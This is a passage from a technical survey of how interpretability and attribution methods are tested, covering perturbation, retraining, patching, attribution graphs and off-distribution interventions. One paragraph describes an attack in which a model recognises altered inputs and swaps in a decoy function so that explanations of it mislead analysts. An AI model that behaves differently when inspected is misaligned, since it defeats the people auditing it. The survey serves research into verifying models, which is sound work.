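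If this is right, better measurement won't end the disagreement, because the measures don't estimate the same quantity. Which claim matters depends on what the explanation is used for. Shanklin and colleagues work through a case from consumer lending. In the United States, a lender that denies someone credit must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile, then naming the factors with the largest shares.

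The purpose of the notice helps determine the reference profile. Applicants want to know why the lender denied them instead of approving them, which favours a profile close to the approval threshold. An example in the official guidance supports this choice by comparing the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, although the researchers illustrate the procedure with a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

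Attributions are harder to test when features interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each interacting feature 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. The two measures from *ERASER*, applied to log-odds, give conflicting results on whether this is the best pair.

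| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Late payments, short history | 7.0 | 6.5 |

No other pair of factors does better on sufficiency than the pair the bank chose. But correcting the credit history alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. The same is true of credit use, so if the bank's record of it were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. These notices are partly meant to help people find errors, which counts in favour of comprehensiveness.

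Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend that lenders rank factors by the effect of correcting each one. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so a notice based on single corrections would mention neither. The purpose of a notice can therefore be a reason against using a measure without fully determining what should replace it.

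### Whether a perturbation test is another attribution method

All four measures are open to Ju and colleagues' objection that a test which alters words is itself an attribution method. For example, when only one word is deleted, AOPC equals that word's leave-one-out score.

Ju and colleagues compared leave-one-out, Marg and HEDGE and showed that any of the three can rank first, depending on how the words are altered. The order also depended on the alteration when they measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. Marg scored better than leave-one-out when they replaced words with BERT's suggestions (0.617 against 0.666), but worse when they deleted the words (0.588 against 0.526).

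HEDGE came last on both measures, whether words were deleted or replaced. It came first only after Ju and colleagues changed the test to its advantage by padding the low-scoring words and leaving the high-scoring ones in place. They take this as further evidence that the way words are altered determines which method wins. But the new test also changed *which* words they altered. Removing high-scoring words tests whether the output depends on them, while removing low-scoring words tests whether the remaining words are sufficient. HEDGE computes its scores by padding everything outside a span of text, so it was designed to measure sufficiency. Some of its success may come from the switch to testing sufficiency and not from the padding.

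Unlike an attribution score, the measured effect of an intervention can't be wrong about that intervention. But it settles only claims about that change to that input. For example, the effect of deleting a word doesn't show what would happen if the word were replaced or if two words were deleted at once.

Researchers who compare methods by such tests should therefore state how they changed the input with each result they report. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) partly does this by reporting AOPC for both deletion and padding, and it cites Ju and colleagues as the reason.

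*Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses the opposite approach for networks that outline structures in medical scans. KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, computes scores by masking many combinations of regions, and the evaluation masks regions in the same way. A deletion curve can still expose a poor fit, because one number per region can't reproduce the effects of all combinations. But a good curve supports only a claim about this kind of masking. The evaluation would also be an unfair way to compare KernelSHAP with a method built around a different replacement value.

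Some researchers alter the input and examine how the attribution scores change, rather than the output. If a few synonyms leave the prediction unchanged but rearrange the scores, they call the attribution method unreliable. Ju and colleagues reply that the model itself may have switched to relying on different words, in which case a faithful method should change its scores. To show this can happen, they trained a two-part model on film-review sentences, in which the first part selects 20% of the words and the second part sees only those. They then searched for synonyms that would change the selection but not the prediction. Altering 10% of the words left no overlap between the old and new selections in 31.8% of sentences, even when they counted synonyms as the same word.

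### Inputs unlike the training data

An intervention can correctly measure how a model responds to a changed input and still provide little evidence about the original prediction. A photograph with squares of random noise, or a review reduced to five disconnected words, is unlike anything in most models' training data. The output may fall because the input is unusual rather than because the missing features mattered.

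Ju and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that takes this to the extreme. The attacker trains a classifier to recognise altered inputs and combines two models:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like an ordinary input} \\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks altered} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $f$ scores loan applicants by income alone, and $\psi$ always returns 0.2. For an applicant whom $f$ scores at 0.9, setting any single feature to an unusual value switches the model from $f$ to $\psi$, and the output drops to 0.2. Leave-one-out then gives every feature the same score of 0.7, including those that $f$ ignores. Every measurement is correct, but the scores don't show what determines the output for real applicants. Ju and colleagues think that an analyst who looked inside the model would notice the switch. An ordinary network has no such switch to find,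 but it can still respond differently to altered inputs than to normal ones.

The problem is worse for some measures than for others. The film reviews in *ERASER* average 774 tokens. With a rationale of 1% of the tokens, comprehensiveness leaves about 766, which still read like a review, while sufficiency leaves about 8. A deletion curve starts with the original input and moves farther from the training data with each step, so the last part of the curve is usually the least informative.

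Training the model on masked inputs in advance, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B, avoids the problem but isn't an option for a model that already exists. Researchers have tried retraining the model after altering the input, choosing more natural replacements, and making the same alteration to randomly chosen features as a control.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". As Cai and colleagues describe it, the analyst removes the highest-scoring features from every example in the dataset, retrains the network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. The network is then tested on the same kind of altered inputs it was trained on. If the scores identified the important features, accuracy should fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues found that removing the features chosen by many popular methods reduced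 accuracy no more than removing random ones.

One objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the scores explain. In the earlier example, two features always have the same value. Suppose the original network outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, so a faithful method gives $x_1$ the highest score. After ROAR removes $x_1$, the new network learns to use $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, which makes the scores look worthless. A method that wrongly put $x_2$ first would get the same result. Changing each feature separately in the original network would distinguish the two methods, because only $x_1$ affects its output.

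ROAR is a reasonable test of whether a network could learn the task without certain features, which is a question about the data. Cai and colleagues similarly say that ROAR rewards a method for finding every feature relevant to the task, even if the model did not use them all.

They attribute much of the poor performance to the sign of the scores. ROAR removes features from the highest score to the lowest, so those with large negative scores remain. A negative score often belongs to a feature that several classes share and that favours a rival class more strongly. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and both logits are equal, so each class has a probability of 0.5. A feature that adds 1 to the logit of the first class and 2 to the logit of the second lowers the probability of the first to

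$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^2} \approx 0.27$$

If the analyst explains the probability of a class, a feature shared with other classes can get a negative score even though it raised that class's logit. Once ROAR has removed the features with positive scores, such shared features can become the best remaining evidence, and the retrained network learns to rely on them. Accuracy then stays high, which is taken as a failure of the attribution method.

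Cai and colleagues suggest ranking features by the absolute size of their scores, or reversing ROAR by keeping the highest-scoring features and removing the rest. They tried ROAR and the reversed test on three small image datasets with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. With 90% of the features removed, all three methods did worse than random under ROAR, and integrated gradients was the best on one dataset and the worst on another. In the reversed test, integrated gradients came first on every dataset.

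Another proposal is to keep the original network and retrain only its last layer, which takes about a hundredth of the time of full retraining. This partly answers the objection that ROAR tests a different network, because the frozen layers still process the image as before. But the new last layer may use outputs of those layers that the old one ignored.

The explanation in terms of signs is convincing, but the evidence for the new tests is weaker. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to do best because of its theoretical properties, and they treat the fact that it did as evidence that the tests work. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, it did well on a convolutional network but hardly better than random on SwinT, a vision transformer, and this time they looked for the fault in integrated gradients rather than in the tests. A test can't show which methods are good if researchers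 trust its results only when the expected method does best. Integrated gradients also had an advantage on all the datasets, because the tests replaced removed features with the same baseline that it uses.

Regardless of what happened on SwinT, integrated gradients can give a score of 0 to features that affect the output. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 0 along the whole path, so both features get a score of 0. Yet setting either feature to 0 raises the output to 1.

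### Random controls under two interventions

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model unchanged and compare each explanation with random choices of words. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and compute how much of the output survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{f(x_R) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}$$

Here $f(\varnothing)$ is the output for an empty input. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 for an empty input, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. The paper then computes the retention for 50 random sets of two words. If the explanation has higher retention than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

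Retention is a rescaled version of sufficiency, so it has the same limits. For the function $x_1x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$, the explanation $\{x_1\}$ has a retention of 0, and $\{x_3\}$ has a retention of 0.375.

Basu and Chakraborty ran the test with two interventions. Deletion removes all the other tokens. Infill replaces them with passages from other texts in the dataset, which keeps the input at a normal length. They tested attention weights and gradients on four English tasks and on sentiment data in six other languages, using seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows some of the English win rates.

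| Model and task | Scores | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence implies another | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence implies another | Gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence implies another | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, full film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, film-review sentences | Attention | 60.6% | 52.4% |

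For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention rates slightly above gradients under deletion, but gradients lead by 41 points under infill. Attention's win rate differs by 44 points between the two interventions, which is exceptional. Across the 21 combinations of model and short-text task, deletion gave attention a higher win rate than infill in 14, and the median difference was only 1.7 points. The next largest gap was 11 points. On full film reviews, infill usually gave the higher rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review badly damages the input.

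Infill removes information but also adds evidence, which comes from the new passages. Basu and Chakraborty filter out words that give away the label but acknowledge that this doesn't remove all such evidence. An explanation can therefore do well under deletion and badly under infill without either result being wrong. The words that attention selected for Llama 3.2 may preserve its answer on their own but not alongside text that supports a different answer.

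The random sets undergo the same intervention as the explanation, and Basu and Chakraborty argue that this cancels the effect of unfamiliar inputs. But the comparison cancels only effects that are equal for both sets. For example, two adjectives and a noun look more like normal text than three scattered function words, so the model may handle them better for that reason alone. Their results for other replacement values also suggest that the cancellation is incomplete. On 100 film-review sentences, attention scores for GPT-2 had a win rate of 59.8% when the other tokens were deleted, but 12.9% when the unknown-word token replaced them and 13.4% when a padding token did.

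Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low win rates to degenerate outputs and use neither replacement in their main tests. Their scoring may also lower the rates, because it counts a tie between an explanation and a random set as a loss. If the model gave the same output for every masked sentence, even an ideal explanation would have a win rate of zero.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations "anti-faithful", meaning worse than random. The term fits gradients for GPT-2 on sentence pairs, which had a win rate of 29.5%. But half of the 18 are within five points of 50%, and the reported margins of error for other low win rates are about five points. Ties could also account for part of the shortfall.

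Other settings matter as much as the intervention. For GPT-2 on German text, increasing the share of tokens kept from 10% to 50% lowered the win rate of gradients from 54.5% to 42.0% and raised that of attention from 47.2% to 66.6%. On English sentence pairs, rewording the prompt raised the win rate of GPT-2's gradients from 14.7% to 68.6%.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both interventions and treating agreement between them as strong evidence of faithfulness. They check whether agreement is reliable on cases whose outcome they consider known. For four sentences, gradients selected words such as "a" instead of the adjectives, and both interventions gave a win rate of 0%. But those selections look wrong only because a reader expects other words to matter, which is a judgement of plausibility. The paper's examples of faithful explanations already had high win rates under both interventions,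 so they aren't independent evidence that such agreement is reliable.

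## Interventions inside the network

Tests that alter only the input can show that a word affects the answer, but not how the effect travels through the network. Many claims about propagation concern this route. Rollout, for example, scores a token by summing over the paths along which it is supposed to reach the final position. If two networks give the same output for every input, no input test can distinguish them, even if only one works as claimed.

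*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) discusses a network that adds three numbers. It might compute $x + y$ and then add $z$, or compute $y + z$ and then add $x$. Both versions turn (1, 2, 3) into 6, and replacing any input has the same effect on the output in both. A propagation method that shows $x$ and $y$ combining before $z$ is added is right about the first version and wrong about the second. To find out which version we have, we need to change a value inside the network.

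### Four kinds of intervention

Ablation sets an internal value to zero or to its average. It can refute the claim that the output depends on a location in the network, provided that nothing else compensates for the loss. It reveals much less about what the location holds. Suppose a network computes $x + y + z$, with $x + y$ held at location $L_1$ and $z$ at location $L_2$. At the input (1, 2, 3), both locations hold 3, and setting either to zero lowers the output by 3. An attribution method would probably score them equally, although $L_1$ combines two inputs and $L_2$ only copies one. Geiger and colleagues object to attribution methods because a single number doesn't show which values a location combines.

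For activation patching, researchers often choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a sentence with a singular subject and the same sentence with a plural one. If the subject's number reaches the verb through a certain position in layer 4, copying that position's vector from the plural run into the singular run should move the prediction towards a plural verb. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a measure of how far it moves:

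$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen output. If the singular logit minus the plural logit is 4 in the singular run, −4 in the plural run and 2 after the patch, the recovery is −2/−8, or 0.25. The patched location then carries some of the difference between the sentences, but most of it passes through other locations. The measure becomes unstable when the two unpatched outputs are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero.

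An analyst can patch in two directions, by corrupting one component in a normal run or by restoring one in a corrupted run. The direction matters when components combine non-linearly. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses both directions to distinguish three ways components combine. The table shows how this works for two components that are both 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted run.

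| How the output depends on the two components | Corrupting one in the normal run | Restoring one in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: it needs both | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR: it needs at least one | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Adder: each supplies half | 1 → ½ | 0 → ½ |

An analyst who only corrupted components would conclude that neither part of an OR gate matters.

A component usually sends its value to several later components, and patching it changes what all of them receive. To test a claim about one connection, the analyst passes the new value to one recipient and the old value to the others. This blocks one path and leaves the rest open, so it can refute a claim that information takes a certain route even when the component clearly matters. The main disadvantage is that a deep network has an enormous number of paths.

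An interchange intervention is a patch for which an algorithm predicts the exact output. Suppose we hypothesize that $L_1$ holds $x + y$. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but insert the value of $L_1$ from (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3, or 12. Any other output refutes the hypothesis, but 12 doesn't confirm it, because the patched network would also output 1 + 5 + 6, or 12, if $L_1$ held $y + z$. Taking the value from (4, 5, 9) instead distinguishes the two cases, since the output would be 12 if $L_1$ holds $x + y$ and 15 if it holds $y + z$. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. With three digits from 0 to 9, that means a million pairs.

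Geiger and colleagues studied two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contain several quantifiers and negations, and a known algorithm derives the answer phrase by phrase. A model based on BERT was right on 88.5% of the test pairs and a BiLSTM on 46.3%. The researchers searched each model for locations where swapping vectors had the effects that simplified versions of the algorithm predicted. The BERT-based model partly matched the algorithm, while the BiLSTM did not.

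The search is the weakest part of the argument, because trying more locations makes an accidental match more likely. Work by Sutter and colleagues suggests that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough non-linear search can match any algorithm to a network (cited in Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*).

### When another component compensates

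Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if a later component responds to the loss. Consider an output $m$ that depends on two activations:

$$m = a + 0.8\,b, \qquad b = \max(0,\ 1 - a)$$

In the ordinary run, $a = 1$. This keeps $b$ at 0, so all of $m$ comes from $a$. The table shows the results of several interventions.

| Intervention | $a$ as $m$ receives it | $b$ | $m$ | Change |
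|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Set $a$ to 0 and let $b$ respond | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Set $a$ to 0 and hold $b$ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Send $a = 0$ to $b$ only | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| Set $b$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating $a$ lowers $m$ by only 0.2 because $b$ switches on and replaces most of what $m$ lost. If the analyst holds $b$ at 0, $m$ falls by 1. The loss of 0.2 is the total effect of removing $a$ when the network can respond, and the loss of 1 is the effect through the direct path alone. The path through $b$ adds 0.8, which brings the total effect to −0.2. The two path effects add up exactly here because $m$ is a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$, which isn't true of most outputs.

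An attribution method that gives $a$ a score of 1 would therefore fail one ablation test and pass the other. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $a$ a score of 0.2, with the opposite results. Neither result shows which method is better until someone states whether $b$ is allowed to respond.

Ablating one component at a time is also misleading for this pair. Ablating $a$ lowers $m$ by 0.2 and ablating $b$ has no effect, yet ablating both lowers $m$ by 1. Patching in both directions doesn't help here. Restoring $a$ to 1 in a run where it was 0 raises $m$ from 0.8 to 1, the same 0.2, because it compares the same two runs in reverse order. Holding $b$ fixed while changing $a$, or ablating both, exposes the compensation.

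Researchers call it self-repair when other parts of a trained model compensate for an ablated component. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka Attribution* that the effects of components need not combine linearly. They cite McGrath and colleagues, who ablated attention layers in a language model and found that later layers compensated. A small ablation effect in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the component did not contribute in the original run.

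Self-repair also complicates claims about circuits, sets of components thought to carry out a behaviour together. A circuit is necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when the analyst replaces everything outside it. In the example, $a$ is sufficient but hardly necessary. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because models have redundant pathways, and they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

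### Estimating a patching effect from a gradient

Patching every component takes one run each and, as Arora and colleagues point out, a complete account would also need every combination, which means $2^n$ runs for $n$ components. Researchers therefore often use a gradient estimate of each effect:

$$\Delta m \;\approx\; (h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\Big|_{h_{\text{old}}}$$

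Here $h$ is the internal value, $h_{\text{old}}$ is its value in the original run and $h_{\text{new}}$ is the replacement. As with gradient times input, we add the products for all entries if $h$ is a vector, and one backward pass is enough for all components. (Arora and colleagues subtract the new value from the old one, so their scores have the opposite sign and are positive for components whose replacement would lower the output.)

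The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly between the two values. It fails if the slope changes on the way, which is more likely when the replacement is far from the original value. Saturation and compensation can both change the slope. In the compensation example, standard software treats the slope of $b$ as zero at $a = 1$, so the slope of $m$ is 1 and the estimated effect of setting $a$ to 0 is −1. The measured effect is −0.2. The estimate misses the compensation because $b$ is inactive in the original run. It equals the effect of setting $a$ to 0 with $b$ held fixed, which the ordinary ablation doesn't measure.

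Edge attribution patching applies the formula to every connection in a network. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls it a "scalable but imperfect" solution and introduces a version based on integrated gradients. The slope of $m$ with respect to $a$ is 0.2 everywhere between 0 and 1, so multiplying the average slope by the change in $a$ from 1 to 0 gives the measured effect of −0.2. Completeness guarantees an exact result for any single component, but methods that move many components at once to save computation lose this guarantee.

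### Testing every connection in a model of the fly's visual system

Judging how good such estimates are requires measuring the effect of every component, which is feasible in a small network. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) used flyvis, a model of the part of a fruit fly's brain that processes motion. The model's wiring follows a map of the real brain, and its developers trained the remaining parameters to estimate motion in videos. It has 64 cell types and 604 connections, each representing all the contacts from one type to another.

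Dhawan intervened on every connection separately in ten trained copies of the model, for two behaviours. In one, the model detects the direction of a moving grating. In the other, it gives the wrong direction for a grating whose contrast inverts as it moves. Dhawan replaced each connection's current with zero, with its average over videos of motion in other directions, or with its value in the other behaviour's video, and measured the effect as the fraction by which the output fell.

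The table compares these effects with two kinds of score, the gradient estimate and integrated gradients. A matched score is calculated using the same replacement value as the intervention. The last column shows how many of the 20 connections with the largest effects were also in the method's top 20.

| Scores | Computed for | Tested against | Spearman's rho, moving grating | Spearman's rho, inverting grating | Top 20 found |
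|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 10.0 |
| Gradient estimate | Zero | Average | 0.190 | 0.062 | 9.7 |
| Gradient estimate | Average | Average | 0.884 | 0.860 | 13.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Average | 0.122 | 0.007 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Average | Average | 0.565 | 0.385 | 10.1 |

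The gradient scores predicted the order of the zeroing effects almost perfectly but were nearly useless for predicting the order of the averaging effects. A likely reason is that the two interventions remove different things. If a connection carries a large, steady current, for example, setting the current to zero removes a lot, while replacing it with its average changes almost nothing. Measurement noise doesn't explain the difference, because repeated measurements of the effects correlated at 0.98 or more. Dhawan concludes that the low correlations mostly reflect a mismatch between the question and the score, not a failure of the methods.

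The most important connections were easier to identify than the full order. With unmatched gradient scores, a connection in the true top 20 outranked a randomly chosen connection outside it 93.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% for matched scores. On average, about 39 less important connections still ranked above each of the top 20 with unmatched scores, and about 18 with matched scores.

The simple gradient estimate did better than integrated gradients, which averages the slope, but this is not good evidence that averaging slopes makes the estimate of a single change worse. Dhawan's version of integrated gradients scaled all 604 connections up together, while each intervention changed only one.

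Dhawan also checked whether the methods tend to overlook inhibitory connections, which reduce the activity of the receiving cells. With matched scores for the average replacement, the gradient estimate left 72 of the 400 most influential connections (20 for each model and behaviour) outside its own top 40, and half of those 72 were inhibitory. Integrated gradients left out 127, of which 44.1% were inhibitory. Since 43% to 46% of the most influential connections were inhibitory overall, there is no clear sign that either method misses inhibitory connections more than excitatory ones.

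The experiment also shows how a replacement value can produce a false success. In one test, Dhawan looked for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's behaviour while all the others carried their average current from the same video. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections per set. But only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The other 13 couldn't have carried information between them, so it must have come from the replacement currents, which still reflected the video.

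When the connections outside the set carried no current, no search succeeded within 60 connections. Adding connections in order of their measured effects took a median of 320 of the 604. Even a perfect ranking by single effects is therefore a poor guide to which connections work together. Arora and colleagues found something similar in language models. They learned scores by repeatedly keeping a random number of the highest-scoring components, replacing the rest, and adjusting the scores to preserve the model's answer. These scores did better than ranking by measured single effects on a benchmark that also keeps the top components and replaces the rest. That is expected, because the scores were trained for this task, but it confirms that choosing which components to keep together is different from measuring their single effects.

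### Correct order and correct size

Dhawan writes that attribution scores give meaningful effect sizes only for the intervention they were built for. The results support a narrower conclusion, because every measure in the table depends only on the order of the scores.

Testing estimates of effect size requires a measure such as the effect-size error from *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The measure applies to gradient estimates because, unlike rollout scores, they are in units of the output. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the estimate correctly ranks $a$ above $b$, but its error for $a$ is 0.8, four times the measured effect.

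The use determines whether the order of the components or the size of their estimated effects matters. An analyst who wants a shortlist of components to ablate needs only the order near the top, while predicting whether a change will flip the model's answer requires the size.

### Checking attribution graphs of language models

Attribution graphs are the most ambitious propagation claims that researchers have tested by internal intervention. A graph shows how features inside a language model activate one another on the way from the prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic. They train a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic.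 Each edge in the graph has a strength of

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is its weight on the target. As in several propagation methods for transformers, freezing the attention weights and the normalisation makes the contributions add up exactly.

The imitation may not work the same way as the model. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest transcoder into an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. For the graph of a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they acknowledge that matching outputs don't guarantee the same mechanism. They therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

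For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku contained one route that worked out the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the feature for numbers ending in 6. This suppressed the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact, as the graph predicted, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they did the same to the feature for numbers ending in 9, the model answered 91. The intervention supports the claim of separate routes, but it doesn't establish what the model calculated without the digit. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but 6 + 6 would suggest 92 rather than 91.

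They also ran systematic tests. They scored one feature's influence on another by adding up the strengths of all the paths between them, then ablated the earlier feature and measured the change in the later one. The scores predicted the order of these effects well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.72. The scores also predicted effects on the model's output better than the direct edges alone or the size of a feature's activation did.

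Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the graph's version of the model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Errors in the response's direction grew slowly from layer to layer, while errors in its size grew drastically. Larger transcoders made the size errors worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the original model rescales its vectors after a change and the graph's version doesn't.

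Some design choices made these tests easier to pass. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention weights at their original values during the interventions. The graphs are also built on the assumption that these weights are fixed, so the tests couldn't reveal effects that occur through changes in attention. For each group of features in the acronym example, they reported the range of layers in which the intervention suppressed the output most, which favours large effects.

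A graph computed with frozen attention doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. For a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

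The graphs also normally omit inactive features, which is a problem when a feature matters because something suppressed it. In the earlier example, $b$ is 0 in the ordinary run, so a graph would leave it out and would not show that ablating $a$ switches it on. Ameisen and colleagues found a real case in which features for known names suppress features that make the model decline to answer. To find such suppressed features, they suggest looking for those that a single ablation would activate.

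The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* now lets other researchers run these checks. It builds attribution graphs and lets users set features to any value and observe the output. The later ablation tests on the image model FLUX.1 use the same approach.

### Internal states the network never produces

Setting $a$ to 0 while holding $b$ at 0 creates a state that the network can't reach in an ordinary run, because $a = 0$ always gives $b = 1$. This is harmless in the example because $m$ is a simple weighted sum. It could matter if the network also contained a unit $c = \max(0,\ a + b - 1.5)$. For any $a$ between 0 and 1, $a + b$ is 1, so $c$ is 0. Sending $a = 0$ only to $b$ makes both of $m$'s inputs 1, and if $c$ receives the same inputs, it rises to 0.5. The analyst would then measure the effect of a unit that is inactive in ordinary runs.

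Grant and colleagues call such units hidden pathways. They argue that unnatural states are common, beginning with a geometric case. Suppose the network's states for some class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another can produce a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that this can happen with almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates.

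Grant and colleagues then measured the problem in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping learned directions between inputs. In all three, the difference between altered and natural states was larger than the difference between two samples of natural states. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of such experiments wrong. The interventions on attribution graphs raise the same concern, because reversing the sign of a feature's activation makes it negative, and the transcoder never produces negative activations.

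A small network shows how an unnatural state can mislead. It reads four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and has three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network assigns the input to class A if their sum is positive. Each class has two natural states. The intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a state from class B.

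| State | $h$ | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, after the intervention | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, after the intervention | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
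| Average of the class A states | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The intervention turns both class B states into class A, but this does not by itself show that the network uses the added vector to recognise class A. In case 1 the change comes entirely from $u_3$, which is inactive for every natural state, whereas in case 2 it comes from $u_1$, which is also active for a natural class A state.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. Both cases support the claim that adding the vector changes the network's answer. Case 1 refutes the stronger claim that the vector reproduces the way the network normally recognises class A, but an analyst can see this only by examining the hidden units. An unnatural change can also be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, any change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ has no effect on that layer's result.

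One remedy is to move each altered state to the nearest point among the averages of natural class A states. Grant and colleagues report that the change of class then disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused it. This inference is doubtful because, in the last row of the table, both altered states move to the average of the two class A states, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A either. The change also disappears in case 2, where $u_3$ was never active. Averages of natural states can thus be unnatural themselves. Grant and colleagues also suggest checking which units switch on only after the intervention, which identifies the problem in case 1 without also removing the change in case 2.

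Their main remedy, for methods that learn which directions to swap, is a penalty on the distance between the altered state and the average of natural states in which the relevant variables have the intended values. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing how often the swap produced the predicted answer. On artificial data, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Directions learned this way also worked better on classes left out of training, which is some evidence that they came closer to what the network uses.

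The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for recognising which unnatural states are harmful. Some harm also appears only in certain contexts. To show this, they add a third class, C, to the small network, along with a context value that favours it. After the intervention in case 1, the network chooses class A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above, although no natural state would lead to C at any value below 1. An analyst who tested only low context values would miss this failure. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far altered states depart from natural ones and repeating each intervention in several contexts.

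## Models with a known answer and controls that should fail

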